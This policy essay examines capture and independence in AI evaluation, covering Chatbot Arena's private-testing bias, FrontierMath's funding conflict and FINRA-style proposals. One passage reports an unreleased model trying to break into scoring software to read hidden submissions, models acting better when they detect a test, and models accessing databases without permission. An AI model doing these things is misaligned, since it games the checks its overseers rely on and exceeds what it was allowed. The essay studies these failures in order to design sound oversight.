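Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as an academic project and became one of the best-known rankings of AI models. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors who haven't all played one another. If two models have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that users prefer A is

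$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A 17-point lead means that users prefer the higher-scoring model about 52% of the time, a difference most of them would never notice. But so many models have similar scores that 17 points can move a model several places in the ranking.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard. Google had ten over the same period, and the researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

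Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but chance in the voting gives each measurement a standard deviation of 10 points. One test will give 1,200 on average. The best of ten tests will average about 1,215, and the best of 27 about 1,220.

The researchers tried this on the real site by entering the same model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These experiments are easier to trust than the paper's simulations, which are reported inconsistently. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

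Part of the gain from testing several versions is legitimate, because users benefit if one version is really better and the company releases it. But the Arena didn't require companies to release the versions they tested. Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was tuned for conversation and differed from the version the public could download.

Large developers also received more of the users' questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) shared 29.7%. Developers can train on this data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so it had mostly learned to do well on the Arena.

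The operators, who have since formed the company LMArena, replied that the study contained factual errors, that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that a developer who submits fewer hasn't been treated unfairly. They saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use, but agreed to work on how they chose models for each contest. Opening private testing to every developer is a fair defence only if every developer knows about it and has the resources to use it. Several of the study's authors had a motive to criticise the site because they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and believed its models were shown too rarely. However, anyone with access to the site could repeat the experiment with identical models.

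This is the best evidence of distortion in any of the AI studies. The public has a clear interest in an accurate ranking, and the scores measurably moved away from accuracy. Companies also chose to submit many versions. However, there was no regulation to capture, and Singh and colleagues don't show that any company asked for a biased rule. They think some of the problems arose gradually as the organisers made one concession after another.

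A regulator that copied the Arena's rules would have a more serious problem. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the company can test ten slightly different versions and report only the best result, the chance that at least one passes is 89%, assuming the results are independent. Requiring companies to report every attempt would make the failures much harder to hide.

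### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A company can also gain an advantage by paying for a test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, while earlier models had solved around 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known.

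In January 2025 Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time o3 was announced, and admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the benchmark's problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train models on them, but outsiders could not verify that it complied.

Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result from December. The gap isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably allowed more computing time, and the set of problems had changed.

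Epoch has since published who owns the problems and who can see them, and it withholds some of the solutions from OpenAI. If a model does much worse on problems whose solutions its developer has never seen, it may have been trained on the others. These changes are an improvement, but OpenAI still has more access than its competitors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI made the problems easier or trained on them, so the case establishes little beyond a conflict of interest.

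The same arrangement would be more troubling in a safety evaluation. A company wants its model to score high in mathematics but low on a test of whether it can help make a pathogen. If the company had the questions, it could train the model to refuse those particular requests without removing the underlying ability.

### How the evidence measures up

| Study or dispute | Public interest defined | Shift away from it | Industry deliberately caused it |
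|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Experts disagreed | Feared for the future | Experts described attempts |
| Birhane and colleagues | Only broadly | Not measured | Some deliberate acts, not linked to a rule |
| Tran and colleagues | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes, an accurate ranking | Yes, in scores and access to data | Partly, but no regulator was involved |
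| FrontierMath | Yes, a fair comparison of models | Not shown | Not shown |

None of these studies compares successive drafts of a safety evaluation and traces a change to pressure from a company. NIST's published drafts and comments could allow such a study of its documentation standard, but outsiders can't study the White House's framework this way because it is unpublished.

### Safety research as an argument against regulation

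Companies might also use evaluations to avoid regulation altogether. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 between technology that helps people avoid a law and efforts to change the law. They argue that companies can use evaluations to change the law. When companies design the tests and promise to take precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability, officials come to see the companies as the technical authorities and may settle for voluntary commitments.

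Their examples include a 2024 statement by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the science of AI evaluation was so new that legislators shouldn't be too prescriptive too early. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly urged the government to focus on developing evaluations, which it also called new.

The companies were right that the science was immature, and a law that required a bad test could do harm. But if the tests are too immature to put into law, they are also poor evidence of safety, so a company that makes this objection can't fairly cite them to show that its model is safe. It would be informative to see whether companies drop their objection as the tests improve.

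Amodei made the statement while publicly asking for changes to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. Legislators made several of the changes, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which suggests that it wasn't just trying to prevent regulation. The governor later vetoed the bill. These changes were to legislation rather than an evaluation, and whether they left the public worse off is still a matter of opinion.

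Yew and Judge explain how a useful test could also serve a company's political interests, but their explanation isn't evidence that this happened in a particular case. They don't claim that evaluations fail to protect people or that companies are insincere.

### Would regulation make capture more likely?

Opponents of AI regulation use the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. Dickinson argues that legislators who rush to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture instead, because the technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and policymakers who know how little they understand turn to those companies for advice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned that a licensing system for AI would protect the largest developers from competition.

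This is a reasonable prediction about expensive licences, and evidence from medical devices supports part of it, since many more inexperienced firms entered the market after the FDA moved devices into a less regulated class. But the argument applies equally to bad rules and to good rules that are costly. Leaving developers alone is also harmful if one of them releases a dangerous model.

Some people who complain about capture have a financial interest in avoiding regulation. *reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives that name to the tactic of alleging "regulatory capture" to oppose a rule. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations, including those of a16z, which criticised CHAI's planned laboratories. An accuser with a financial interest can still be right, but the accusation needs the same evidence whoever makes it.

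*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and supervise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that were certified would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

Ball wants the private bodies to compete, so that a poor approach doesn't become the only one. Competition might also limit capture, because a company that won over one body would not control the others. But developers would choose their own certifier, and leniency is an obvious way to attract them. Ball recognises this risk of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. Much would depend on whether the government could tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one, which requires the expertise it is supposed to get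 from the private bodies.

The protection from lawsuits is a bigger weakness of Ball's plan. Rogers's study of medical devices suggests that fear of being sued makes companies more careful. The plan would weaken that fear for one kind of harm in return for certification, so certification would have to prevent more harm than the threat of those lawsuits would have.

Two of Ball's other arguments apply to any AI testing body. A rule that covers every model above a fixed level of computing power or ability will eventually reach small companies, because models like last year's best become cheap to build. Ball would therefore regulate the leading companies rather than individual models. He also notes that competitors who share safety information directly may break antitrust law. This is a good reason to have an intermediary, public or private. Without one, a company might use the law as an excuse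 to share nothing.

### Capture by a movement

Some critics worry less about companies than about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its followers see an AI catastrophe as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Donors connected with the movement have funded much AI safety research, and Politico reported in 2023 that they had also funded fellowships for AI advisers in Congress. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the government's AI Safety Institute because of his links to the movement.

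Carpenter and Moss define capture as the work of a regulated industry, so this wouldn't qualify even if it were true. The movement could still have shifted evaluations away from the public interest, most likely by influencing which dangers are tested first. People who fear extinction will want tests for biological weapons and loss of control before tests for biased hiring software, while job applicants rejected by that software might reasonably want the opposite.

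CAISI's record is evidence against the idea that the effective altruism movement is the main reason for these priorities. The office has kept its focus on dangers such as biological weapons under the Trump administration, so officials with no attachment to the movement evidently worry about them too.

The AI safety movement's financial ties to industry are a more concrete problem. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic and have also given money to AI safety groups. An evaluator that depended on a donor with a stake in Anthropic would have a conflict of interest when testing models from Anthropic or a competitor, even if the donor never asked for a favour.

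## What the medical record implies for AI evaluation bodies

Every AI evaluator probably has some donor, developer or politician to please, so its independence has to come from rules about who pays, who decides and what it publishes. Medical regulators have tried many such rules. Some would suit AI well, but each has drawbacks, and medicine and AI differ in important ways.

### Where the comparison fails

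A drug company that disagrees with the FDA about a test still needs the agency's approval to sell its drug. The makers of the kidney markers also wanted a formal qualification that only a regulator could grant, so the FDA's reviewers could insist on counting every rat.

AI testers rarely have that leverage. President Trump's June executive order created only a voluntary framework, as the Hoover Institution points out. The government does have blunter tools. In June it forced two of the most capable American models off the market worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. It lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Such a shutdown hurts a developer, but the developer can't learn from it which test its next model has to pass.

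Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the planned testing framework to the FDA. Tech Policy Press objected that the FDA doesn't drop an approval procedure because it might inconvenience drug companies, whereas the White House had just postponed its order.

Biology also changes slowly. ICH took nine years, from 2013 to 2022, to study the two-year rat test and revise its guideline, but its findings still applied because rats had stayed much the same. If an AI test took nine years to validate, the models used to validate it would no longer be in use. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) that a one-time certificate is of little use for a system that changes before it is next measured. The three include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at NIST.

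Unlike laboratory rats, AI models may try to cheat on a test. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had to submit solutions to scoring software. It detected that other models had made successful submissions, which it couldn't see, and looked for a way to break in and read them. A high score obtained that way would measure the wrong skill. The opposite error, in which a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use, is worse for safety.

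Some of the feared harms have already occurred. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. The law requires large developers to report serious incidents, which could eventually give evaluators something like the registries that exposed the ASR hip. But there are no cases of an AI-assisted epidemic to count.

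These differences mostly affect measurement. Medicine is a better guide to how committees behave, because a company that pays for a test has similar motives whether the product is a drug or an AI model.

### Validating a test on 16 models

Suppose an evaluation body has a quick test for whether a model can break into a company's network, and wants to validate it as CiPA validated its heart-cell model. It could proceed as follows:

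1. Skilled testers spend several weeks with each of 28 models, using good tools and plenty of computing time, and classify each one as dangerous or not.
2. The body tunes the quick test on 12 of the models and holds back the other 16.
3. It fixes the questions, the scoring, the threshold and the level of performance it will accept.
4. People who don't know the testers' verdicts run the quick test on the 16.

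Hiding test questions keeps developers from training on the answers. This is a different safeguard from holding back models, which shows whether the test itself works. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, though its first three tasks are in image analysis, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

If the quick test classifies all 16 correctly, its accuracy could still be well below 100%. A test with a true accuracy of $p$ gets 16 independent cases right with probability $p^{16}$. Setting that to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

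$$p^{16} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.83$$

So a test that is wrong about one model in six would still have roughly a 5% chance of a perfect result. Other results give these bounds:

| Result | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 16 of 16 correct | 83% |
| 15 of 16 correct | 74% |
| 59 of 59 correct | 95% |
| All six dangerous models caught, if only six of the 16 are dangerous | 61% of dangerous models |
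| 16 of 16 correct, but with only four independent results | 47% |

The fourth row matters most for safety. The test caught all six dangerous models it was tried on, but with so small a sample, it might still miss almost 40% of dangerous models.

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. CiPA's drugs were as different as a beta blocker and an antipsychotic, but AI models are more alike. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and each builds new versions with much the same data and methods as the last. Many smaller models are adaptations of a few open ones. Developers also train models on the output of other companies' models, and Kahn reports that some people suspected Moonshot of doing this with Kimi K3. If the 16 models come from four families, and a test that is right about one member is always right about the others, the body has only four independent results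 rather than 16. Real families are probably less uniform, so the true bound would lie between 47% and 83%.

Altered copies of one model could partly replace independent ones. A developer could train some copies in a harmless skill that stands in for the dangerous one and remove the relevant knowledge from others, so the right answers are known in advance. Like moxifloxacin in a heart-rhythm trial, the copies would show that the test can detect an effect when there is one. The developer should also train some copies to hide the skill whenever a task looks like a test. A quick test that clears those copies isn't safe to rely on, and neither are the skilled testers if they clear them too. However, a deliberately trained skill may be easier to find than one that emerged by itself.

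The body could also copy the rat study and record a prediction for each new model before the skilled testers start work. But at one new model a month, it would need almost five years to reach 59 models, and by then the earliest results would be badly out of date. The body will probably have to use tests supported by little evidence and publish how little there is. Nguyen and colleagues want any new body to state plainly that its early evaluations carry only "provisional confidence".

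### A regulator that can overrule

The FDA can refuse to recognise one clause of a device standard without anyone's consent, but a regulator that dislikes a clause in an ICH guideline has to object while the experts are still drafting it.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would combine two American models to give the supervisor of an AI standards body more power than either model provides. The federal energy regulator can order the private body that writes standards for the electricity grid to propose one on a given subject, but it can't impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can rewrite the rules of FINRA and the other bodies it supervises. Thomas would let an AI supervisor request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate, since companies would rather write a rule themselves than have one imposed on them.

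A deadline like that might have ended the ten-person oximeter test sooner. But the FDA's replacement for it is still a draft after almost two years, so the supervisor would need a deadline too.

Government oversight slows self-regulators down, as a Cato Institute essay on the history of American securities regulation explains. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and an early SEC chairman said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress made more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. Courts have also favored more federal oversight, because Congress can't give a private group coercive power without supervision. An appeals court recently found that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

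A private body that could keep a model off the market would therefore need close supervision, and might become as slow as the agency it was meant to improve on. The Cato essay proposes letting private bodies write technical standards and run tests while the government keeps the power to block a release. That division seems right, because technical details need frequent updating, but a decision that could cost a company billions of dollars should go through a proper procedure even if it takes longer.

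### Money kept apart from the standard

Drug companies ran the validation of the engineered mice and paid for most of it. The validation included only six substances that cause cancer in humans. The companies might have chosen the same substances if somebody else had paid, but their funding gives people reason to wonder whether it influenced the choice.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND together with a civil liberties group, would run the evaluations.

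Accounting offers a closer precedent for AI evaluation bodies than anything in medicine. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts how professional bodies founded an international committee for accounting standards in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the members of its successor became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began to be paid by a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The committee reformed because it wanted the regulator's recognition, and AI testers would have to arrange a similar incentive.

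Someone still has to provide neutral funding, and a small budget can cause long delays, as it did for the bone-density project. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly a million dollars a year, so CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for about ten.

Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass it on to their customers. Under Nguyen and colleagues' strict rule, this money couldn't pay for specifications, because much of it would come from AI companies. But no developer could withhold it after a bad result, which removes most of the danger. Tech Policy Press has described a third option, in which a separate non-profit would run a pooled fund for independent assessors. If contributions are voluntary, companies can still stop paying.

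Independence from industry may also leave experts less knowledgeable. Those who never work with a developer's engineers could easily write a specification that no one can test.

### Who chooses the auditor

The leading kidney marker looked less accurate after an outside pathologist re-read the Novartis slides. The company's own pathologists were not necessarily dishonest, but their employer wanted the marker to work.

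The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar separation for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal overstates the problem by saying that safety claims rely entirely on tests run by companies or by testers they select, since the British and American governments also test some models. But an auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and having a third party assign auditors would remove that reason.

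A company that expects a bad result can choose not to opt in. The clearinghouse would also become the one office worth influencing, and with so few qualified auditors, it might have to choose between a team with a conflict of interest and a team without the right skills. CHAI's planned laboratories failed partly because no one had worked out who would want to pay for them. Connecticut may soon provide some evidence on that question. According to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by fathomai, which advocates independent verification, the state has authorised a voluntary pilot in which it sets safety goals and independent experts check whether products meet them.

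National security agencies can also assess their own work. Under the June order, the NSA's director sets the standard for which models the government examines and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would add outside assessors from research centres that work mainly for the government. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from the developers they would assess, though the extra step would take time and resources, according to the proposal. The centres also depend on defence contracts, so they would find it harder to contradict the Pentagon than to contradict OpenAI.

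### Access that a company can't withdraw

An evaluator without access to a model is in much the same position as NEST, the device-surveillance centre that struggled to sign up partners with data. In the United States, developers mostly decide what to show evaluators, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, Fortune (2026) reported in January.

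Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and access into the same agreement, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover unreleased models that a company uses internally, which the White House's framework seems not to cover.

An office that could examine unreleased models from every leading developer would be one of the most attractive targets for spies anywhere. Companies could fairly demand strict security before they agreed to this access, but they could also use that demand to delay. An evaluator that can work only inside secure buildings will also be slower and more expensive, and will find it harder to hire foreign experts.

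### Results for each group

The pulse oximeter test combined all errors in one figure, which hid the errors on dark skin. A safety evaluation could do the same. Suppose a tester sends a model 900 dangerous requests in English and 100 in other languages, and the model wrongly helps with 1% of the English requests and 20% of the others. The overall failure rate is 2.9%, which looks tolerable.

The average is even more misleading here than it was for oximeters, because an attacker can choose the language in which the model fails. Evaluators should report the result for the worst group as well as the average, and do the same for kinds of task, levels of user skill and amounts of computing time. The Cato essay's plan for separate testing bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biology, would at least keep the results for those fields separate.

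Each extra group needs enough questions of its own, and device makers complained about the same kind of demand when the FDA asked for 150 volunteers. More groups also produce more false alarms. If a tester checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of looking bad by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testers can retest any group that looks bad, but this takes time, and a developer waiting to release a model will resent the delay.

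### Published disagreement

ICH's guideline on long animal studies records that its experts disagreed about the evidence, but not who disagreed or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether nine months was a sensible compromise. The report on the rat study is more informative because it shows how often the regulators disagreed with the companies and with one another.

AI evaluators could publish their disagreements without publishing dangerous details. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. At the public level, a body could report that two of its seven evaluators thought a model was too risky to release because of its skill in biology.

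The American government has been moving in the opposite direction. According to Tech Policy Press, news emerged days after the June order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Lawyers and lobbyists can also use published dissent to attack a decision. A developer whose model fails will quote the one evaluator who would have passed it. Evaluators who expect to work for a developer later might not dissent if their names are published, so it may be better to publish the reasons without the names.

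### Dates for review

ISO's oximeter test, which used ten volunteers, stayed in place for years after published research had identified skin colour as a problem. A fixed review date would at least have forced the committee to discuss it. AI tests will go out of date much faster, and Nguyen and colleagues want a body's charter to require regular revision. They also want the body to certify a developer's procedures and monitoring rather than a single score.

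The rule that decides which developers a body covers also needs review. Thomas would first cover developers of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations and later switch to a test of ability, because computing power measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do. The supervisor would make the change, since established companies could set the threshold in their own favor if they controlled it.

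Frequent revision makes scores hard to compare from year to year and forces small developers to keep paying for new tests. Evaluators can make scores easier to compare by running the old and new versions on the same models for a while. Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby. If a test lapses automatically on its review date, a company that dislikes it can get rid of it by prolonging the committee's debate. The old test should therefore stay in force until the new one is ready.

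### The argument over FINRA

Hassabis's plan for a body like FINRA includes several of these features and has an unusual mix of supporters. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk, who called it a good starting point for discussion, and David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a licence. AI companies would fund the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release, and testing could become compulsory once it had been shown to work. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary testing but wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory. Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

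Defenders of the model emphasise speed, expertise and pay. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI develops faster than federal rules can be written. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published a call to abolish FINRA. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry fees and faster procedures. But Congress has never done so, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organisations. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals scrutinised.

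The argument from pay is more convincing than the one from speed. Simcoe found that internet standards took longer as companies became more involved, and device regulators dropped industry members from their international forum to work faster. A self-regulatory organisation might still be quick if its own staff wrote the rules, as Thomas proposes, and the companies only voted on them.

Critics at two think tanks reject self-regulation as a substitute for law. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, accepts self-regulation as one part of a system but worries about locking in an arrangement that benefits a few incumbents at the public's expense. In *Fear Itself*, from the same institute, Wilkins (2026) wants workers and civil society involved in oversight. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, from Brookings, focuses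 on how to make developers' decisions serve the public interest.

FINRA's record gives the critics some support. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved it. The consultancy has an interest, since it advises law firms on securities cases. A former head of enforcement said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In 2026 FINRA lengthened the interval between examinations from four years to six for some firms, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. At a House hearing in March, an investor advocate called FINRA's rule revision a "path towards securities industry appeasement", as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported. But witnesses there generally wanted FINRA to stay independent, with closer supervision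 by the SEC. Longer intervals might also free examiners to visit riskier firms, so none of this proves capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to grade the bonds they wanted to sell, and the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. The comparison only partly fits FINRA, because a bank could switch agencies if it disliked a grade, but a brokerage can't switch to a more lenient regulator. Compulsory fees to a single body therefore carry less risk than fees to an evaluator the developer picks. The comparison applies better to plans for competing certifiers, such as Ball's. Competing evaluators in the Cato essay's plan would face some of the same pressure, as the essay acknowledges. The comparison also strengthens the case for a clearinghouse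 that assigns auditors.

A single body can still be too friendly to the companies on its board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public governors' interests can shift over time. Thomas would require each new independent governor to win majorities of both the industry and the independent governors. That should produce governors whom companies respect, but it would also let companies reject anyone they expected to be difficult. For accounting standards, regulators can veto board members instead, which seems safer.

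### When politicians control the tests

Supporters of a private body can fairly argue that a government regulator would be exposed to political pressure. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has since answered to the White House. A new AI regulator would too, so a president could tell it to pass a friendly company's model or fail a critic's.

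Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in auditing AI, told Fortune (2026) in May that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool" for the administration to own. Her fear is reasonable given CAISI's history. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's models were also among those the administration restricted in June. The restrictions may have had good security reasons, but nobody can check without a published standard.

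Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call this capture, since the pressure comes from politicians, not a regulated industry. Voters are also entitled to elect a government that wants stricter or looser tests. Political pressure becomes a problem when officials change or hide one company's result without changing the written standard.

Thomas would protect a private board by giving its members staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. That would help, but the government would still approve the rules, and a president could put pressure on the board through the companies that elect some of its members, because those companies need the government's goodwill over export controls and contracts.

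International membership could also protect an AI evaluation body from capture. ICH guidelines change only when regulators from many countries agree, so no single government can quietly rewrite one. Nguyen and colleagues would similarly reserve seats for allied governments on an American body. Agreement would take longer, and the United States would have to decide how much of its classified testing to show those allies.
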